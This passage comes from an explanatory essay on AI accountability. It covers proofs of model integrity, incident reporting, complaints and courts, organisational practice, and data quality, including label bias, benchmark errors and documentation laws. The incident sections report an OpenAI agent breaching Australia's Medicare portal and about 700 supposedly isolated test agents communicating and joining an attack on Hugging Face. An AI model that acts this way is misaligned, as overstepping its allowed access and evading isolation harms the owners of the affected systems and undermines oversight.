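The company then rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. If D is the percentage of income that goes to debts, m the number of missed payments and y the years in the job, the formula becomes

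100z = −300 + 4D + 60m − 10y

For our applicant, this gives −300 + 160 + 60 − 20 = −100. The bank's 20% limit corresponds to about −139, and the applicant is above it, so the bank refuses the application.

Finally, the company's software produces a proof that it knows secret weights w that match the commitment and satisfy

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the whole calculation, x is the applicant's facts and y is now the result, a refusal. The auditor's software checks the proof using only the commitment, x and y. If the company had used different weights, it would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed.

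Neural networks need an extra step because they do more than add and multiply. One common operation replaces every negative number with zero. The company handles this operation with a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and proves that each step in its calculation matches an entry in the table.

Such proofs could help catch a company that shows auditors one AI model and sells another. This fraud would resemble the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. With a commitment and a proof for each decision, the auditor could confirm that the model that refused our applicant was the one that had passed the audit. The company could also prove an impact ratio for an agreed set of applicants without handing over their records.

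The method only establishes that a calculation took place as stated. It would not show that the missed payment in the applicant's file was a clerical error, or that the 20% limit was unreasonable. People would still have to decide which statements were worth proving. Full proofs also take a lot of computing, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend them for audits on demand. For a constant stream of decisions, a company could prove a random sample, which takes less computing but gives the auditor only a statistical guarantee.

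### Incident reports

An audit covers the problems the auditor thought to look for, while incident reports cover what went wrong in practice. But the body holding the AI maker to account has to receive those reports early enough to act.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

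The government eventually got information and passed judgement, but for about three months it could not ask OpenAI what the agent had done or check the portal itself. The prime minister's criticism carried no penalty. Existing laws would not necessarily have helped. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Neither law requires a developer to tell the government of another country whose systems its agent has entered, which seems an obvious gap now that agents can reach systems abroad in seconds.

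OpenAI also publishes incidents voluntarily, and had disclosed 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures can help other developers avoid the same mistakes. But when reporting is voluntary, the company decides which incidents to disclose and when. Deng and colleagues note that AI companies lack the established incident reviews of other safety-critical industries.

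### Complaints, regulators and courts

Redress can begin with a complaint to the organisation. If the bank refuses to correct the missed payment, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, which can order a correction or impose a fine. Kun mentions that the British authority fined TikTok over its use of children's data. However, a fine doesn't compensate anyone, so an applicant who wants money for the harm may have to go to court. Job candidates can't sue under Local Law 144, so they depend on the city's department to enforce it.

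In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

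Unlike the embedded assessors, this case has a forum that can impose consequences. The court can compel OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses, and can order remedies if the state wins. It has not yet reached a judgement, so the state's claims remain allegations. Lawsuits are also slow, and if this one takes several years, the court will be judging safeguards for models that OpenAI has already replaced.

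### What principles change inside organisations

Outside bodies see only a small part of what AI companies do, so much depends on whether employees act on their employer's principles. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. In studies from before about 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their job, and testing for it depended on enthusiasts. One study found that informal checks began with "water cooler conversations". More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular tests and internal audits. Some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

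The same review found that in more than 120 of the studies, companies gave responsible AI less priority than building and releasing products. A similar number of studies reported a lack of expertise. Some employees ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Start-ups had even less time and money for this work than large companies.

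This evidence comes mostly from what employees say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so they show much more about jobs and procedures than about whether AI systems treat people better. Few examined generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, although its conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

The BBC is a good test because it had published principles for machine learning years before Cools interviewed 22 of its staff in late 2023. Nearly all the discussion was about software that recommends programmes. The software had once suggested following a serious documentary on eating disorders with a light-hearted programme about liposuction, and the editors saw such pairings as a risk to the BBC's standards.

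BBC staff broadly supported transparency and explainability but disagreed about who was responsible for them. Some named the editorial policy team, others the legal department or the responsible AI group. One designer had "no idea", and another employee complained that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". Some teams considered explainability only once they had a prototype. The principles also gave the BBC little power over its suppliers, and one large technology company refused to disclose how its tool worked.

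The BBC's procedures seem to have had more effect than the principles alone. Projects needed approval from several departments, and one employee said this forced the technical staff to explain their decisions. In January 2024, the BBC introduced a governance framework with committees to review particular uses of AI. Cools considers it a possible model for other media organisations, but the interviews ended before it began, so they can't show whether it cleared up the confusion.

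Organizations can also set up committees and fill in forms instead of changing their practices. Deng and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to discrimination law by setting up personnel offices and procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good conduct even when the employers' practices had stayed the same. The review suggests that something similar may be starting in AI.

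Regulation can still help employees who want to do better. In many of the studies, these employees cited the risk of breaking the law to get money and staff for their work, sometimes before the law had taken effect. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask organisations to justify the trade-offs they made and show what they did about each risk they found. If the bank's managers had bought the loan model unchanged after a committee warned about it, the committee's minutes would not satisfy such a regulator.

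## Data quality: what the other principles need from the data

Everything a bank discloses, explains or defends about its loan model depends on records that people entered, bought or copied. If the records are wrong, the bank can follow every other principle and still mislead applicants.

### Fitness for use

Researchers usually define data quality as fitness for use, a phrase that *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) traces to a 1996 paper by Richard Wang and Diane Strong. By this definition, a dataset's quality depends on what it is used for. The bank's payment records may be good enough for sending reminders but poor for predicting default, because they contain nothing about people it refused to lend to.

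Fitness for use has several dimensions, and the bank's data could fail on any of them:

| Dimension | Requirement | A fault in the bank's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The values are correct | A clerk swaps two digits of an applicant's income |
| Completeness | Nothing the task needs is missing | The savings field is blank for people who save with another bank |
| Representativeness | The cases resemble those the model will judge | Few past borrowers were self-employed, but many applicants are |
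| Consistency | Everyone records the same thing in the same way | One branch enters income before tax, another after tax |
| Timeliness | The values are recent enough | A missed payment stays on file after the two-year period ends |
| Provenance | Someone has recorded where the data came from and what changed since | The bank bought a "segment score", and nobody knows how the seller calculated it |

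A program can list the blank savings fields in seconds, but gaps in representativeness are harder to find because the missing cases have no records. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees studies car crashes using data the vehicles record. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a dataset of 10,000 crashes can lack the 10% of crashes that include 95% of the fatal ones. The bank's data has a similar gap because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

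### From the explanation to the world

An explanation tells applicants something true about their own situation only if three things hold:

1. The explanation matches the model.
2. The model reflects the data.
3. The data match the world.

Fidelity, the usual measure of an explanation's accuracy, measures only how well the explanation matches the model. Suppose our applicant earns €3,200 a month and pays €920 of it towards debts, but a clerk entered the income as €2,300. The four-weight formula then uses a debt share of 40% instead of 29% and returns a risk of 27% instead of 19%, which would have been under the bank's limit. The bank writes that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low for their debts. The letter describes the model's result accurately but is wrong about the applicant, and rerunning the formula on the same data would not reveal the error. The bank might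 even advise the applicant to reduce debt payments to 30% of income, although they are already below that.

A model can also fail to reflect correct data. Suppose frequent job changes predict default among office workers but not among builders. The data on past loans show this difference, but a formula with a single weight for years in the job treats both groups the same, so builders get worse scores than the records of other builders justify. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees said that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average".

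Better explanation methods cannot repair either fault, although a good explanation may help someone notice it.

### A well-measured stand-in for the wrong thing

Data can fail to match the world even when every entry is correct. American hospitals use software to find patients who need extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial program, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their risk scores were in the top 3%.

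At the score that marked this threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The program did not use race. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they had trained it to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, and suggested causes such as poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its cost predictions would have shown no bias.

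In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict:

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
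| --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% |

Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

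The records are more than ten years old, so these figures are a poor guide to today's hospital software, but researchers still debate the error. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The result would depend on the check, though, because comparing cost with illness separately for each racial group does reveal the problem. That comparison requires data on both illness and race.

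A bank could make the same mistake with the label "default". If its staff phone only some customers before a payment is due, its records of defaults partly reflect who got a call. A model trained on these records would learn that customers who got no call are riskier, and a faithful explanation of the model would present this as a fact about the customers.

### Faults that build up

In 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health, farming and credit. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 the United States and 14 four African countries. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data fault that causes further trouble later in a project. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.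 The cascades had four main causes:

- The world was messier than the training data (55% of interviewees). Wind moved cameras slightly, for example, and a system for detecting traffic violations failed.
- The developers did not know the field well enough (43%). A team predicted where poachers would strike, and only learned from the patrollers that most past attacks were missing from its data.
- The people collecting the data had little reason to do it well (32%). A health worker in India stopped making an effort because good data never raised her pay.
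- Nobody had documented the data properly (21%). A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed the format.

Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Developers mostly judged their data by how well the model performed, which is a weak test because they usually train a model on one part of the records and test it on the rest. If most poaching attacks are missing from both parts, the model can score very well and still send patrollers to the wrong places.

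These percentages are based on people's accounts of their own projects, in interviews held before chatbots became common. Gopinath and colleagues ran a smaller set of interviews from April to June 2026, with 16 practitioners from nine organisations. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical AI. The interviews found that poor ownership and missing context were still problems, and that newer systems had added others.

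Faults are harder to trace when a single neural network drives a car. Older designs had separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, which engineers could check one by one. With a single network, the cause could be the camera image, the training data or the inside of the model, a difficulty one interviewee called "pixel to torque". The memory that AI agents build up as they work can also cause faults. One coding agent behaved strangely until its users cleared its corrupted memory, and checking the original datasets would not have revealed the cause. Only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, and 16 interviews are too few to show how common either problem is.

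### Wrong answers in the test data

To measure a model's accuracy, developers compare its answers with labels they assume are correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that a trained model confidently contradicted. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. A label was counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

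The workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors on average. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. The true rate may be higher because nobody checked the items the program did not flag.

Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. But on the wrongly labelled items, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models, and the corrected labels less often. They had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. A model at the bank could do the same. If 5% of the outcomes in the bank's test data are recorded wrongly, a model that predicts every real outcome correctly will score 95%, while a model that predicts every outcome as recorded, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

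The models in that study are now obsolete, but newer tests have similar faults. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known exam-style test, contain errors. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports 221 wrong answers among 4,308, found while converting English tests into Korean. Most were in a set of web questions where several answers were acceptable or the right answer had changed over time. AI can introduce errors too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a medical test for which GPT-4 extracted values from patients' records and may have confused haemoglobin with albumin.

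Programming tests have even larger problems. Three experts had approved each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Of these, 59.4% were flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, since OpenAI selected tasks that the model often failed, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty.

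OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the later models must have passed some of the broken tasks. OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

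### How bad data weaken the other principles

Errors in a test carry over into its scores, even when a company reports those scores honestly. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know about its data, however willing it is. The Transparency Index found that companies revealed very little about their training data. Secrecy probably explains most of that, but one of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees, who works on foundation models, described "the impossibility of knowing" which data are legal to use.

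Openness can spread errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that developers often build new tests from old ones and copy the wrong answers along with the right ones. To find such errors, Land and Bikel compared how 114 models answered about 21,000 questions. Stronger models usually do better on a sound question, so if they do worse than weaker models, the official answer is probably wrong. An AI model that weighed the judgements of several others concluded that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong official answers.

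Openness also makes these faults easier to correct because outsiders can check public tests, but developers may train their models on the same tests. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Accountability suffers when nobody can trace a fault. Gopinath and colleagues report that separate teams often own the data sources, the models and the checks, while nobody owns the whole path. If the applicant's wrong income came from a credit bureau, the bureau, the bank and the software company might each show that their own step worked as intended. Many organisations also rely on suppliers they can't check. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and ten complained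 that they had to trust other companies' compliance blindly.

Finding a fault achieves little if nobody has to respond. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from an independent audit that 15–24% of that test's tasks are unsolvable. Its writer reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

### How explanations expose faults in data

Explanations depend on good data, but they can also reveal bad data. The readable pneumonia model exposed the misleading records of asthma patients, and LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". In the loan case, the applicant may be the only person who would recognise €2,300 as a mistake, which is a good reason for refusal letters to include the values the bank used. An American notice that cites "excessive obligations in relation to income" would not reveal the swapped digits.

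Developers use similar methods on training data. A car engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his team runs its trained model over all its data and rechecks the items where the model's output differs most from the label. This finds misplaced road markings that simple checks miss. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses the Shapley value, the idea behind SHAP, to find faulty examples. In a test on data about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, it flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. One AI model confirmed 191 errors, but three models agreed on only 38, partly because some used a stricter standard for calling a label wrong.

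Using models to check data is circular, because a model trained on faulty labels may not recognise the fault. Explaining single decisions also does little to reveal a badly chosen label. If a busy doctor had been told that the hospital program gave a patient a low score because of low past costs, the doctor might have found that reasonable.

### Datasheets, provenance records and standards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. A datasheet for the bank's past loans would define "default" and disclose that the data exclude refused applicants. It would include only faults its writers knew about, so it would not help with the swapped digits.

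Provenance records can help with those because they track individual items. If the bank had kept the payslip and logged who entered the income and when, a regulator could find the mistake in minutes.

Licence audits check whether the recorded terms of use are correct. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A developer who relied on those labels could easily break a licence without knowing it.

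The ISO/IEC 5259 standards, most of which appeared in 2024, cover data quality for analytics and machine learning. They set out common terms, ways to measure quality, and requirements for managing it throughout a project. An organisation still has to decide which measures suit its purpose and what level of quality it needs.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIDS*, object that documentation and provenance records "often sit beside execution", so the software runs the same way whatever they contain. They want every step in a data system to pass on the evidence for its output, the limits on its use and what may happen next. For instance, the bank's system could send an application to a loan officer whenever no payslip supports the income. *RAIDS* is a research agenda without a working system, but ordinary software could already enforce such a rule.

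### Legal duties

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems, and it will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for their purpose. Providers must also examine the data for gaps and bias, and state what they assume the data measure. Such a rule would have required the developers of the hospital program to write down that they were using cost to represent need, and someone might then have questioned it. The Act also lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

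Article 10 would not help with the swapped digits, since they are in the applicant's file and not in the training data. The GDPR covers that case, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have mistakes corrected.

The Act requires providers of foundation models to publish a summary of the training content, and the European Commission released a template in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A novelist could learn from the summary that a company had scraped a site that hosts her books, but not whether it had used them. The template does not require error rates, so it is more useful to copyright holders than to people worried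 about accuracy.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a similar summary since January 2026. It covers the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of items, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law was vague, took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak. In early 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law at that stage. The trade-secret argument has some merit because developers must publish the summary and cannot submit it confidentially to a regulator instead, though a general list of sources reveals much less than the data themselves.

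### Data too large to document

Few people ask developers of large models to document their training data item by item, which the developers say is impossible for trillions of words from the web. Datasheets and the European template describe sources and methods instead. The bank could document each item, because it has several hundred thousand loans and already keeps a file on each.

Sampling can also give a good estimate of quality. Northcutt and colleagues' program flagged 533,249 of the almost 10 million Amazon reviews in one of their test sets. Workers checked 1,000 of the flagged reviews and found 732 errors, which implies about 390,000 errors among all the flagged reviews. Rare problems are easier to miss in a sample.

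AI systems can inspect far more data than people can. OpenAI argues that they have made flaws in tests easier to find, but its human reviewers judged 249 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken, while its automated process identified 200. It makes sense to use both, with people checking a sample of what the AI approved as well as what it flagged.

Synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates, should be easier to document in one respect, because the developer can log how each item was produced. That log doesn't establish whether the data are good. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees warned that data generated from a few real examples cluster around those examples, so a dataset can grow without becoming more varied. Another trusted simulated distances more than outdoor measurements, which were unreliable. A developer therefore has to record which data are synthetic and test whether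 they suit the task.

The novelist couldn't tell from any of these replies whether a model had learned from her book. She would need to search the training data, which is possible for the few models, such as Apertus, whose developers publish it. Copyright, privacy and competition are therefore bigger obstacles to publishing training data than its size. Even if she found her book and the developer deleted it from the dataset, the existing model would still have learned from it.
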